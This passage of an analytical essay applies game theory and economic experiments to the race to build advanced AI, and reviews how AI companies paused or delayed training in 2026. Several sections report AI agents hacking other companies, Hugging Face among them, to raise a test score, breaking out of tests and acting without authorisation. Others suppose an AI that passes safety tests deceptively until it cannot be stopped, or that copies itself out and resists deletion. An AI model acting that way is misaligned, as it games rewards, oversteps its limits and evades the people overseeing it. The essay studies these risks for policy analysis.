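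| Speed of safety research (g) | Only racing is stable | Both are stable | Only pacing is stable |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | below 39% | 39% to 63% | above 63% |
| 0.75 | below 22% | 22% to 39% | above 39% |
| 0.9 | below 10% | 10% to 18% | above 18% |

The limits are high because profits grow very fast in this example and the firms care only about their own profits. Fudenberg and Koh note that firms that took any of the harm to society into account would be more willing to slow down.

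The middle column is a stag hunt spread over time, and suspicion matters most there. Both firms would prefer to pace themselves, and they do if each expects restraint from the other, but they race if each expects the other to race regardless. A suspected power-seeker has much the same effect as a rival that always races, so restraint makes sense only at a higher level of risk.

But a firm loses less by testing that suspicion if it can watch its rival. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, a firm with a small lead slows down until its rival catches up. If the rival then keeps racing, the leader races too and earns 0.340, compared with 0.345 if it had raced from the start. With the same numbers, the leader earns about 0.370 if the rival slows down too. So slowing down is worth trying if the leader thinks the rival is more than about 17% likely to do the same. That threshold is much lower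 than the 44% to 80% in the first table, because the leader can correct its mistake before it has lost much.

In Fudenberg and Koh's model, faster safety research makes pacing easier to sustain. In Grace's game, by contrast, progress on alignment could turn a stag hunt into a prisoner's dilemma by making it safer to race alone. Fudenberg and Koh's model includes a similar effect, because a racing firm gets beyond the safe limit more slowly if the limit moves faster. But faster safety research also lets firms that pace themselves advance faster, and under the model's assumptions this effect is at least as strong. Still, in the paper's example with steadily rising risk, a joint race can remain stable even if safety research advances almost as fast as the firms do.

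Pacing can also start too late. If the leading firm is already far beyond the safe limit, it may do better to keep racing, because waiting for safety research would mean a long period of lost growth during which a disaster could happen anyway.

### Hidden models

AI companies use some of their AI systems internally before releasing them. In another version of their model, Fudenberg and Koh assume that a rival sees a firm's progress only after a fixed delay. A firm that starts racing in secret can build a lead before its rival notices, and keeps that lead even if the rival races in response.

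At intermediate levels of risk, pacing therefore holds only if the delay in discovering cheating is short enough. With the same sample values, and with safety research at half speed and a constant risk beyond the limit, pacing holds for a delay of up to about seven months if the yearly risk is 59%, but only about one month if it is 45%. Below 39%, pacing fails however short the delay is, and above 63% it can hold however long the delay is. The number of months depends on the sample values, which assume firms are so impatient that a dollar of profit next year is worth only five cents to them today. But for any values, the lower the risk within the middle region, the sooner a firm must be able to discover cheating.

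This version also assumes that an AI model creates risk only after its release. That is already doubtful, because the AI agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 were taking part in an internal test. If hidden models are dangerous too, an actor who races in secret faces the risk sooner, which should make cheating less attractive than it is in this version. Secrecy would still be a problem, and Fudenberg and Koh suggest placing outside evaluators inside companies, which Amodei has promised to do at Anthropic.

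### Racing at an expected loss

A more pessimistic model comes from Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, which he first circulated in December 2025. In it, two states compete to deploy AGI. The first to deploy pays a cost c and gets a prize v if the AI stays under control, while the other gets little or nothing. A takeover costs each of them D. Using q for the takeover risk, as before, deploying first pays

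(1 − q)v − qD − c,

and coming second pays −qD if the second state gets nothing. The possible takeover reduces both payoffs by the same amount, so it cancels out when a state compares them. Each state would rather be first whenever v is above c/(1 − q), however bad a takeover would be. Deploying has a positive expected value only if v is above (c + qD)/(1 − q). Tan calls the range between the two limits the suicide region, because the states race there even though they expect to lose by it.

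Suppose c = 1, D = 9 and the takeover risk is 20%. The suicide region covers prize values from 1.25 to 3.5. If the prize is worth 2, deploying first is worth −1.2 and coming second −1.8, so each state hurries to deploy. Raising D to 90 moves the upper limit to 23.75 and leaves the lower one unchanged, so a worse catastrophe makes the region larger. (One of Tan's proofs subtracts the two limits in the wrong order, but this result still holds.) Tan concludes that even a serious accident would not stop the race unless it led governments to change what the racers stand to gain or lose.

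The pressure to race grows if each state thinks its own AI would be safer. Suppose one state puts the takeover risk at 20% if it deploys first and at 30% if its rival does. With D = 9, deploying first is worth an extra 0.9 to that state, and the lower limit falls from 1.25 to 0.125. Tan calls this extra value a saviour premium. Both states can believe their own AI is safer, although at most one can be right. The worse a state thinks a takeover would be, the more this belief pushes it to race, so the most worried actor may be in the greatest hurry.

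### Why the two models disagree about restraint

Tan thinks voluntary agreements to pause are unlikely to work because they leave the payoffs unchanged. Fudenberg and Koh, however, find that firms can restrain themselves without government help if the risk is high enough. Much of the difference comes from how the two analyses treat the case where nobody deploys. Tan compares being first with being second, which assumes that one of the two states always deploys.

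The result changes if both states wait, because each can then keep the 0 it has now. In the example with a prize of 2, deploying has an expected loss of 1.2, so waiting is better if the rival waits too. This makes the game a stag hunt. If both hurry and each is equally likely to be first, they get −1.5 on average, so by the confidence formula a state should wait if it thinks there is at least a 20% chance that its rival will. If D is 90, less than 2% is enough. The catastrophe still cancels out of P − S, as Tan says, but it stays in R − T, so a worse catastrophe makes a joint pause easier to sustain.

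Tan's follower loses only the prize if the leader's AI obeys. If the follower also lost 9 from the leader's victory, the confidence needed in this example would rise from 20% to 76%. A cautious state might then race for much the reason Tan gives, but out of fear of its rival's victory rather than because the danger of a takeover has cancelled out.

Tan defends his comparison by saying that the race is already under way, so each side should expect the other to continue. If a state is certain of that, racing is also its best choice under the confidence formula. But a state can't be certain that its rival will keep racing just because it has raced so far, since cautious states also race when they don't trust each other. In his model, Tan assumes the mistrust that an agreement would try to reduce.

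The models also differ on whether the race has an end. In Tan's, the first deployment ends the race, and the loser can't respond. In Fudenberg and Koh's, a firm that falls behind earns less but stays in business and can race in return, and this threat makes restraint possible. Anthropic's *2028* describes the competition with China as a continuing contest, which is closer to Fudenberg and Koh's model, as are the frequent changes of leader among today's companies. If AI began to improve itself so fast that a few months' lead became decisive, Tan's model would fit better.

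Tan allows that before that point, a leader can take its time and concentrate on safety if monitoring shows that its rival is still far from being able to deploy. But once a state that is behind can see that its rival is about to finish, it may deploy an unsafe AI in desperation. Transparency can therefore set off a final rush to deploy in Tan's model, while it helps throughout in Fudenberg and Koh's, which has no final moment. Cautious actors would therefore have the best chance of agreeing on restraint before either side is close to a decisive advantage.

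Tan proposes two changes to the payoffs. The first is to make a state or company deposit money before deploying AGI, which it would lose if independent inspectors had not certified the system. To make a racer as careful as someone who counted both sides' losses, the deposit would have to put twice the cost of the catastrophe at stake, which Tan admits is impossible if the catastrophe is global ruin. The second change is for the winner to share the prize with the loser. In the example with D = 9, giving the loser 39% of the prize would have the same effect as the full deposit, and equal shares would remove any reason to deploy first. But the winner would have to keep its promise to share after it had become far stronger than everyone else.

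### Promises that a shift in power makes unbelievable

*Rationalist Explanations for War* (James Fearon, 1995) explains why such promises fail. War destroys lives and wealth, so two states should usually be able to find a settlement that both prefer to fighting. Fearon argues that rational leaders sometimes fail to do so because each side knows things about its own strength and resolve that the other doesn't, and has an incentive to bluff. They may also face a commitment problem, in which both sides can see a good settlement but one of them would have a reason to break it later.

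Suppose two states are dividing something worth 100. Today each would have a 50% chance of winning a war and would lose 10 by fighting, so each could expect 40 from a war. An equal split would give each of them 50. But in a few years, AI will raise one state's chance of winning to 90%. That state could then expect 80 from a war, so it will not accept less. The other state can then expect at most 20, whatever its rival promises now. It would do better to fight today, even though both would gain from an equal split that lasted.

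A state that expects to fall behind in AI may race, steal its rival's models or sabotage the rival's data centres while it still can, even if it believes that the rival's present leaders are sincere about not seeking power. Those leaders might change their minds once they were ahead, or their successors might. A cautious government can therefore have good reason to fear a rival that isn't yet power-seeking.

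The order of events therefore matters. Anthropic wants the United States and its allies to secure a lead of 12 to 24 months over China, and expects AI safety talks with China to go best once they have it. A large lead would give China more reason to want an agreement, but also more reason to doubt that the United States would keep it. If China saw the lead coming, its reason to race would be strongest before the talks began.

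Smaller shifts in power give the weaker state less reason to fight now. In the example, if the stronger state's chance of winning rose only to 70%, the weaker one could still get as much as 40 from a later settlement, the same as from fighting now. An agreement that keeps the two sides' relative strength roughly constant therefore requires less trust than one in which the leader pulls ahead and promises to compensate the other side afterwards.

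## When people disagree about whether a takeover is coming

Actors can also end up racing because they disagree about the danger. The shared interest in avoiding an AI takeover only motivates actors who think a takeover might happen. Each actor responds to its own estimate of the risk, even if that estimate is wrong.

Take two companies with the same aims. Compared with a joint pause, each values winning at 1, a rival's victory at −1 and a takeover at −9, so each has a threshold risk of 10%. One of them believes that the takeover risk is 3%, and the other believes that it is 30%. By their own estimates, they can expect these payoffs:

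| | Believes 3% | Believes 30% |
|---|---|---|
| Both pause | 0 | 0 |
| It races alone | 0.70 | −2.00 |
| It pauses alone | −1.24 | −3.40 |
| Both race | −0.27 | −2.70 |

The optimistic company does better by racing whether or not its rival pauses, as in a prisoner's dilemma. The worried company has stag hunt preferences, so it would pause if its rival did, but it will race because this rival won't pause. Neither company wants power over anyone. Getting to know each other better wouldn't help, because the worried company would only learn that its rival intends to race.

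Both would still prefer a joint pause to a joint race, so an agreement could work if inspectors exposed any cheating immediately. But suppose the optimistic company also thinks it would win a joint race 70% of the time. The race is then worth about 0.12 to it, more than a joint pause, so the company is in deadlock. The two kinds of confidence may well go together, since a company that thinks highly of its engineers may expect them to finish first and to keep the AI under control.

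### Experiments on groups facing a common disaster

Economists and biologists have used games played for money to study how people respond to a shared danger. In *The collective-risk social dilemma and the prevention of simulated dangerous climate change* (Milinski, Sommerfeld and colleagues, 2008), each member of a six-person group started with €40 and could put €0, €2 or €4 into a common account in each of ten rounds. If the account reached €120, everyone kept their remaining money. If it didn't, the chance of losing that money was 90% in ten groups, 50% in another ten and 10% in the last ten.

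Five groups reached the target when the chance of loss was 90%, one did at 50%, and none did at 10%. A fair share of the target was €20 per person, which left each player with €20. A player in a group that paid nothing could expect to keep €4 at a 90% risk, €20 at 50% and €36 at 10%. The threshold risk in this game was therefore 50%, and the groups at 10% were right to accept the risk. The result at 90% is less encouraging, because half the groups missed the target, though not by much, when the risk was far above the threshold.

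Players in that experiment knew exactly how much they had to pay to be safe. Barrett and Dannenberg (2014), in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, withheld that information from some groups. In their experiment, 500 students in groups of ten bought chips to prevent a disaster that would cost each of them €15. Each student could buy up to ten chips at €0.10 and ten more at €1, and every chip bought paid €0.05 to everyone in the group. Some groups knew that they needed 150 chips. The others knew only that the number was in a range around 150, with every number in the range equally likely.

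The width of the range changes the game. An expensive chip costs its buyer €0.95 after the €0.05 return. If the range is 10 chips wide, one more chip cuts the chance of disaster by a tenth, which is worth €1.50 to the buyer. If the range is 20 chips wide, the same chip is worth only €0.75, so the buyer does better to leave it to others. The dividing line is a width of 15 / 0.95, or about 15.8 chips. Below it the students were in a stag hunt, and above it they were in a prisoner's dilemma. They behaved accordingly:

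| Chips needed | Groups certain to avoid the disaster | Students who bought at least as many chips as they had pledged |
|---|---|---|
| 150 | 8 of 10 | 98% |
| 145 to 155 | 4 of 10 | 80% |
| 140 to 160 | none | 55% |
| 135 to 165 | none | 46% |
| 100 to 200 | none | 18% |

In a 2012 experiment, Barrett and Dannenberg found that people cooperated just as well when they were unsure how bad a disaster would be. Cooperation collapsed only when they were unsure what threshold would trigger the disaster.

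Nobody knows where the danger begins in AI either. Suppose a takeover will come with one of the next 20 generations of models, each equally likely, and a company will build any generation whose risk is below 10%. The next generation carries a 5% risk, so the company builds it. Each time nothing happens, the risk from the following generation is slightly higher. The company stops after ten safe generations, when the risk from the eleventh reaches 10%, but at the outset it had a 50% chance of causing a takeover before then. If everyone knew that the eleventh generation was the dangerous one, the same company would build ten and stop.

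### What carries over to AI

The players were mostly students with a few tens of euros at stake. Governments deciding about superintelligence would have far more to lose and far more time to think, and they could inspect and punish each other, which the players could not. But the games also left out several things that make it harder to agree on an AI pause. Nobody gained power over the others by refusing to pay. All the players faced the same loss and knew the same odds. And a group could succeed even if one member paid nothing, as long as the rest made up the difference, while a single holdout can defeat a pause.

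*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) added a rival by pairing up people recruited online. Each played a company that chose between safe and unsafe development in every round. Unsafe development earned more and moved a player forward 1.5 steps instead of 1, and the player who got furthest won a prize. But a winner who had chosen unsafe development in every round had a 10%, 60% or 90% chance of losing everything, depending on the version of the game. The chance was proportionally smaller for winners with fewer unsafe rounds.

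Raising this maximum risk from 60% to 90% made no significant difference to how often the 338 people analysed chose the unsafe option. Their general willingness to take risks, measured in an earlier task, didn't predict their choices either. Their rival's last choice was a better predictor. When the two players were level and one had last chosen safe development, that player's odds of choosing the unsafe option were almost twice as high if the rival had just chosen it. Players who had fallen behind also tended to take more risks.

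These last two findings need replication because they come from an analysis that Fernández Domingos and Han had not planned. The experiment also had no version without a rival, so it can't show that rivalry made people ignore the risk. And a player who won unsafely risked only their own money, whereas a takeover would harm careful players too.

Merhej, Melo and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Collective Action under Risk Diversity*, simulated players who learn from experience. The players met in groups of six and avoided a disaster if at least three of them contributed. Half the population had a higher chance of loss than the other half. Widening this gap reduced total contributions even when the average risk stayed the same, because high-risk players did not make up for what low-risk players stopped contributing. Merhej and colleagues point out that a player who only believes its risk is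 low behaves like one whose risk really is low.

*Communicating sentiment and outlook reverses inaction against collective risks* reports an experiment in which communication kept cooperative players contributing even when their group was behind, but did not change how determined free riders behaved.

### Why the least worried keep going

The companies still racing at any moment are likely to be less worried about the danger than others that could race, because those that thought it too great might have stopped already or never started. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) shows that this selection can cause harm even if everyone involved wants only the common good.

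Suppose that building a certain AI would be bad for the world, with a value of −1 on some scale. Several companies could build it, and each will do so if it thinks the value is above 0. Their estimates are right on average but have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 1. Each company then has a 16% chance of wrongly deciding to build. The chance that at least one does is about 50% with four companies and 75% with eight. The company that goes ahead is the one with the largest error in favour of building.

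An agreement that needs every member's consent has the same weakness, because the member with the lowest opinion of it can block it. Bostrom and colleagues therefore recommend that people in this position act on their own judgement less readily than they would if alone. In one of their examples, where initiatives are as likely to be good as bad, each of four people should go ahead only if they estimate the value to be at least 1, instead of at least 0. This is good advice for someone who cares about the common good, but a company racing for its own benefit has no particular reason to take it.

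The physicist Joseph Rotblat's story combines this problem with fear of a rival. In 1939 he realised that splitting uranium could produce a chain reaction and an enormous explosion, and he vowed to tell nobody. When war broke out he changed his mind, because he thought the Germans were probably working on a bomb. He told colleagues, which set off Britain's bomb project. He later left the Manhattan Project after concluding that he had overestimated the German threat.

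AI companies' errors are correlated, because their researchers read the same papers and move between companies. This makes it less likely that only one company is wrong and more likely that they all are.

Motivated reasoning can bias all the companies' estimates in the same direction. People tend to look harder for flaws in arguments they would like to reject, so a founder whose fortune depends on AI being safe enough to build may sincerely underestimate the risk of a takeover. In the example above, if every company's estimate is too favourable by half a standard deviation, the chance that at least one of eight builds the AI rises from 75% to 95%. A researcher may be biased in the other direction if their funding depends on the danger being large.

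Still, a company that races isn't necessarily optimistic. As in Tan's model, it may race even though it expects racing to leave it worse off. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, find that competing firms do this if the market for AI exceeds a certain size.

### Telling an optimist from a power-seeker

Suppose an honest optimist believes the risk is 3% and has a threshold of 10%. A power-seeking actor believes the risk is 30% but has a threshold of 50%. His threshold would be only 10% if winning gave him no control over other people. Both race, and both may say in public that the risk is small.

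If new tests convinced both the optimist and the power-seeker that the risk of a takeover was 20%, only the optimist would stop. An observer could therefore ask each to say in advance which test results would make him stop, then watch what he does when those results arrive. Someone who changes his criteria every time they are met is either seeking power or engaging in motivated reasoning.

Removing the chance to gain control would have the opposite effect. Suppose several countries would jointly own and supervise whatever the winner built, while the winner kept the profits and the fame. The optimist would still want to go ahead because he thinks the project is safe and worthwhile, but the power-seeker would now want to stop because his 30% estimate is above his new threshold of 10%. So an observer can learn a lot from whether someone accepts limits on what he could do with a successful AI,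 such as outside checks for secret loyalties.

Both tests can be wrong. An honest optimist may refuse joint ownership because he distrusts the other owners, or keep his test results private to protect trade secrets. A power-seeker may also convince himself that the risk is 3%, and then he will pass any test of sincerity. Private records from before anyone was watching are better evidence than public statements, but outsiders rarely see them until a lawsuit makes them public.

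### What the people in charge say they believe

Among the heads of the leading American AI companies, Amodei and Musk have both put the chance of disaster at 10% or more. Altman has said only that it is not zero, and Hassabis that it is probably not negligible. Roussel and colleagues recount that in 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind signed a one-sentence statement saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Musk and Meta's Mark Zuckerberg did not sign it.

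These figures are hard to compare with a threshold. A chief executive's estimate of the chance of disaster may include misuse and war as well as a takeover. It also usually covers the whole industry, while he may think his own company's AI is much safer. He also has reasons to give a higher or lower number than he believes. A high number makes his product sound powerful and his company responsible, and a low one reassures customers and investors.

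Roussel and colleagues report that researchers' median estimate of the chance of human extinction is around 5%. In the largest survey used in their model, between 49% and 62% of researchers put the chance of an extremely bad outcome below 10%. Suppose a government would pause if that chance were above 10% and race if it were below. If it asked one of these researchers at random, the answer would be about as likely to favor pausing as racing. The survey dates from 2023, and researchers may have changed their minds as AI has improved.

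The American public is more worried. In February 2026, 63% told the Pew Research Center that AI was advancing too quickly, and 2% said too slowly. In a Yahoo News/YouGov poll in October 2025, 53% thought it at least somewhat likely that AI would destroy humanity someday. An earlier YouGov poll, in 2023, found 43% at least somewhat concerned about AI causing extinction, but people can be concerned about something they think unlikely, so the two figures don't establish a trend. Roussel and colleagues take such polls, along with experts' public statements, as signs that people increasingly see losing control of AI as harmful. But much of this evidence is about how likely people think a disaster is, not how bad they think it would be.

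Xi Jinping has mentioned loss of control over AI as a risk in a speech, and Chinese regulators have given similar warnings, but none of them has named a probability. A leader who thought the risk was 1% and one who thought it was 30% could both have given that speech, so foreign governments can't tell from it which game China is in.

### A takeover without a visible warning

Many people expect beliefs to converge as the danger gets closer, which would require visible signs of the danger. But an AI with its own goals might behave well while it was weak, because its developers would retrain it or switch it off if it misbehaved. It might act on those goals only once nobody could stop it.

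Good behaviour would then drive beliefs further apart in relative terms. Suppose an AI passes a safety test that a safe system always passes. The worried company thinks a dangerous AI would recognise the test and pass 95% of the time, so its estimate of the risk barely moves, from 30% to 29%. The optimistic company thinks a dangerous AI would pass only half the time, so its estimate falls from 3% to 1.5%. After five such independent tests, the worried company's estimate is still 25%, while the optimistic company's is 0.1%. Both have reasoned correctly from what they believe about the tests. They would have to settle whether an AI can fool the tests before the results could bring their estimates together.

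Humans could also lose control without any deception. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that economies and governments serve people's interests largely because they need people as workers, customers and taxpayers. If AI does the work more cheaply, a firm that insists on human employees and human decisions will lose out to one that doesn't. A state funded by taxes on AI companies has less reason to listen to its citizens. Each change makes the next easier, because companies that profit from replacing people can use the money to influence laws and public opinion.

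People could gradually lose control to AI even if no AI seeks power, and aligning each system with its owner's wishes would not prevent it. It might not feel like a disaster either. Kulveit and colleagues describe a version in which people get richer for a long time while their share of economic power shrinks towards nothing. There would be no single event to change sceptics' minds. Fewer people also have an interest in stopping this than in stopping a sudden takeover, because the owners of AI companies would gain for years before they too lost control.

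A slow process leaves more time to correct mistakes, and voters who notice their incomes or influence falling could demand changes while their votes still count. Kulveit and colleagues reply that organising would become harder as AI gave states more influence over what people think. They also admit that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the process. Their argument depends on AI replacing people in nearly every role, including those where customers or voters might insist on a human.

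### Whether a clear incident would bring beliefs together

Two companies can disagree about the size of the risk and still both keep a pause. Suppose an AI copies itself out of a company's data centre and resists attempts to delete it for a week. If both companies in the first table think this is four times as likely in a world heading for a takeover as in a safe one, the worried company's estimate rises from 30% to 63% and the optimistic company's from 3% to 11%. The gap between the estimates is wider, but both are now above the companies' 10% threshold, so both companies would keep a pause if they trusted each other.

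If the optimistic company thinks the incident is only twice as likely in the dangerous world, its estimate rises to about 6% and it keeps racing. It might feel reassured because people regained control. The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 can be read either way, since the agents broke out of a test but humans stopped them. An optimist can blame almost any incident on one company's carelessness, especially if that company is a competitor.

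How much an incident helps may also depend on how precisely it shows where the danger lies. Hurlstone, White and Newell (2025), in *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, gave 40 groups of six people a game much like that of Milinski and colleagues. Ten groups knew that they needed to collect $120. The others knew only that the target lay between $0 and $240, but halfway through, some of them received a warning that narrowed the range. The groups that collected at least $120 were:

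- 90% of those that knew the target from the start
- 30% of those that never got a warning
- 40% of those that learned it was between $84 and $156
- 70% of those that learned it was between $108 and $132.

With only ten groups of each kind, the difference between 30% and 70% could be due to chance, although groups that got the precise warning paid significantly more in the second half. Still, only two of those ten groups collected the $132 that would have made them completely safe. An AI incident would probably resemble the vaguer warning, because it could show that systems of a certain kind are dangerous without showing how much more capable they must become before nobody can stop them.

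One advantage of a public incident over a private discovery is that everybody sees it and knows that the others have too. In a stag hunt, each side needs to know that its rival is also worried. If a company catches its AI scheming in an internal test and keeps quiet, perhaps to protect its share price, it learns that the risk is 30% while its rivals still believe it is 3%.

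## What companies and governments did as the risk became visible

On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had hacked into at least two companies, including Hugging Face, to get a higher score in a test, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. Rival companies and governments therefore learned of the danger at the same time. If all of them were cautious and lacked only a shared warning, they should then have started to slow down together. The race should have continued if some preferred to race, or if each suspected the others of wanting to. Over the next four months, OpenAI and Anthropic each held back some of their training for weeks at a time, but no group of companies or governments agreed on a joint pause.

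### Promises to pause

Five months before the attack, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause. Its responsible scaling policy, a set of rules for handling dangerous models, had committed it to stop development if it thought its models were unsafe, whatever its rivals did. Transformer's *The end of voluntary pauses* reports the company's reasons. Jared Kaplan, its chief scientist, said Anthropic had hoped such commitments might lead to a treaty or a law, but neither had come about. Holden Karnofsky, who helped invent this kind of policy, wrote that the promise had created pressure to understate what models could do in internal risk assessments. Any company that promises to stop at a certain level of danger has this problem if its own staff judge whether it has reached that level.

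Anthropic also argued that withholding a dangerous model does little good if other companies release theirs. This holds if the first dangerous AI determines the outcome, but not if each additional one adds to the danger. Anthropic still promised to keep to its original commitments whenever it has a substantial lead over its rivals, which is when it would lose least by pausing. In the new policy, Anthropic says it "cannot" make certain commitments alone. Shakeel Hashim of Transformer thinks "will not" would be more accurate.

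On 4 June Anthropic became the first leading company to call explicitly for a globally coordinated way to pause, Axios reports. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* dismisses Anthropic's offer to slow down if every rival did the same as "a pledge that never has to be kept", because at least one rival will refuse. A cautious actor in a stag hunt would make this offer, but so would a company that wanted to race and was sure a rival would refuse.

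The employees' July statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), had 1,386 signatures at the latest count. It calls only for tools to pace automated AI development, doesn't specify a capability level at which pacing should begin, and doesn't commit the signatories to anything if it is ignored, so signing required little of them. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* that OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the statement within hours of its publication.

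The statement may still have helped people at rival companies learn that they shared a concern. John Schulman, the chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, said he signed because it helps establish "common knowledge" that coordination might be necessary. He also wanted companies to start designing ways to coordinate before the government became involved. Ilya Sutskever, who now runs Safe Superintelligence, commented that pacing can work only if it is international, and that doing it badly could make things worse.

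Slowing down alone would put any of the companies at a disadvantage, which is why Axios calls their situation a prisoner's dilemma. The same is true in a stag hunt, and Altman's remark that pacing is "in everyone's interest" is consistent with both games. The games differ in what a company would do if its rivals had already stopped, and neither Altman nor the signatories said what they would do in that case.

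### Companies that slowed down alone

The two companies held back training on at least four occasions:

| Company and time | What it held back | For how long | What prompted it |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, summer | Some AI training | Two weeks | The attack on Hugging Face |
| Anthropic, summer | Training of some unreleased models | Several weeks | Unauthorised actions by its models in tests |
| OpenAI, September | Training and evaluation of its most capable models | Unclear | Safety and security work |
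| Anthropic, November | Pretraining of its next model | At least six weeks | A stricter standard, with no incident |

None of these decisions depended on a rival doing the same. They show that a company can slow down briefly on its own without investors or customers immediately forcing it to return to its earlier pace. They are weaker evidence that it would accept a long delay, because a company with a lead of a few months can lose two weeks and still be ahead.

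The summer pauses also had an ordinary business purpose. Nolan writes that both companies traced the problem partly to reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error to earn a reward and may discover that cheating also earns it. More of this training could have built the same fault into the next models. Companies that sell AI agents to businesses would want to fix such a fault even if they weren't thinking about a takeover. Redwood Research, one of the outside groups that examined OpenAI's agents, thought the agents had been pursuing a high score and not a longer-term plan, so an optimist could regard the problem as a defect that engineers can repair.

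OpenAI introduced monitoring that alerts its safety staff within 30 minutes and pauses the work if they can't resolve the problem in that time. Anthropic built a system that blocks a model's attempts to escape from a test. It had also moved about 150 engineers from products to security since April. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Nolan that the pauses were a good first step, but that the world needs predictable pacing that outsiders can verify. He added that serious preventative controls still seemed to be missing.

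Anthropic's delay in November went further because no accident had forced it. Amodei announced on 30 November that Anthropic had moved the start of its next model's pretraining from November to January. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of building a model, in which it learns from huge amounts of data. The company wanted time to improve the model's alignment and protect its weights, the numbers someone would need to steal to copy it. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the company also moved more than 100 technical employees away from work on making models more capable.

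Amodei calls a six-week delay very substantial in such a close race. If Anthropic's lead over its nearest American rival were three months, the delay would use up nearly half of it. It would use up 12% to 23% of the lead over Chinese companies six to twelve months behind.

The delay looks small relative to Anthropic's rate of progress. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, an Associated Press report, describes a review by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. With access to Anthropic's internal data, METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, largely because AI was helping to build them. At that speed, Anthropic could stop completely for six weeks a year and still progress about 1.8 times as far as it did the year before. Anthropic can also keep improving its existing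 models during the delay, so it has not stopped completely.

Anthropic also adopted a waiting period. After it trains a model that advances the frontier, it will wait 14 days before using that model for research on making later models more capable, as Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*. Safety research is exempt. The wait is meant to give people time to study each model before it helps build the next. Anthropic loses little, since it can keep using the previous model during those two weeks and gives up only the new one's extra help. Amodei wants Congress to require everyone to wait 60 to 90 days.

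Companies held back releases too. Anthropic withheld its Mythos model from general release from February to June. Tech Trenches quotes Amodei as later saying that this had probably lost the company "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". In September OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for release in October, because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised tasks in internal tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026). By the end of November Anthropic had also paused the general release of new frontier models until it could detect misuse better.

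These decisions cost the companies sales and protected the public from misuse. They slowed the race only if the companies also stopped using the models internally.

### Agreement in words

In September, Amodei gave two reasons for wanting the whole industry to slow down. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer because it was helping to build its successors. The second was his worry that within 6 to 12 months, a group of agents as misaligned as those in the Hugging Face attack, but more capable, could take over the entire internet with a network of hijacked computers. He thought a pause would have made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the dangers of later ones. He now believed an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk if researchers used it to work on alignment.

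Six weeks is about 6% to 12% of the time Amodei asked for. He expects the rest to come from coordination among companies, which he says is legally difficult without government support, and then among governments. The only one of his three steps that Anthropic took alone was to let outside evaluators work inside the company with access like that of employees, which it has since begun to do. This step doesn't slow Anthropic by itself, but it could let others check a later promise to slow down.

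His rivals' replies were mostly friendly. Altman agreed that "we need to pace the frontier" and pledged that OpenAI would admit outside evaluators too, while Musk posted "Dario is right", according to the news agency ANI. Mark Zuckerberg implied that the industry did not need to slow down together, and pointed to Meta's delay of its Muse model over safety concerns as an example of a company acting alone, ETV Bharat reported. Stephanie Chan, a Google researcher who signed the July statement, counts Demis Hassabis among the leaders who have publicly supported having the ability to slow down, though that ability might never be used.

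Meanwhile, all three leading companies kept releasing new models, among them OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker. Logan Kilpatrick, a manager at Google, had said in September that the company was seeing early signs of AI improving itself. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 ten days after Amodei's first essay, and two more models on 9 November, while it was delaying its next one.

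The release dates don't show that Google and OpenAI took advantage of Anthropic's restraint, since a model released in October may have finished most of its training months earlier. Anthropic's rivals also had little chance to respond to its delay, which it first disclosed on 26 October in the prospectus for its share sale. To know whether they would match a slowdown, we would need to see what they decided to train after they heard about one.

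OpenAI published its own proposal, *People must remain in control of the future*, on the same day as Amodei's second essay. In it, Altman and Greg Brockman write that it is imperative to keep building smarter AI, but that there should be limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. The limits could rise as safety measures improved and people's abilities grew. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) describes a second principle, under which a developer would have to prove that it had adequate safeguards before passing each of a series of capability levels.

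Under Amodei's 90-day waiting period, a company can build anything as long as it builds slowly enough, whereas under OpenAI's limit it might have to stop at some level for years. The limit would require a larger sacrifice, especially from someone who hopes to gain power through superintelligence, but so far it has no number. OpenAI suggests defining the levels partly by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. A model that predicts text better is usually more capable, but perplexity doesn't measure whether it will follow orders, and OpenAI wants other tests as well.

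OpenAI also promised to publish its progress on perplexity, although this information is commercially sensitive. It says that its September pause came at a "real competitive cost" and that it makes major safety decisions without knowing whether other companies follow similar standards. Publishing the scores could help reduce that uncertainty. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, pacing is easier to sustain if rivals notice quickly when someone speeds up. But the scores would help with this only if they covered OpenAI's unreleased models and someone outside the company could check them.

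In the same statement, OpenAI says it would rather never build superintelligence than give up humanity's control over its future. Amodei similarly writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely. Both companies accept in principle that some level of takeover risk is too high. Neither says what that level is, so both can make the promise in good faith and keep building.

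### Washington and Beijing

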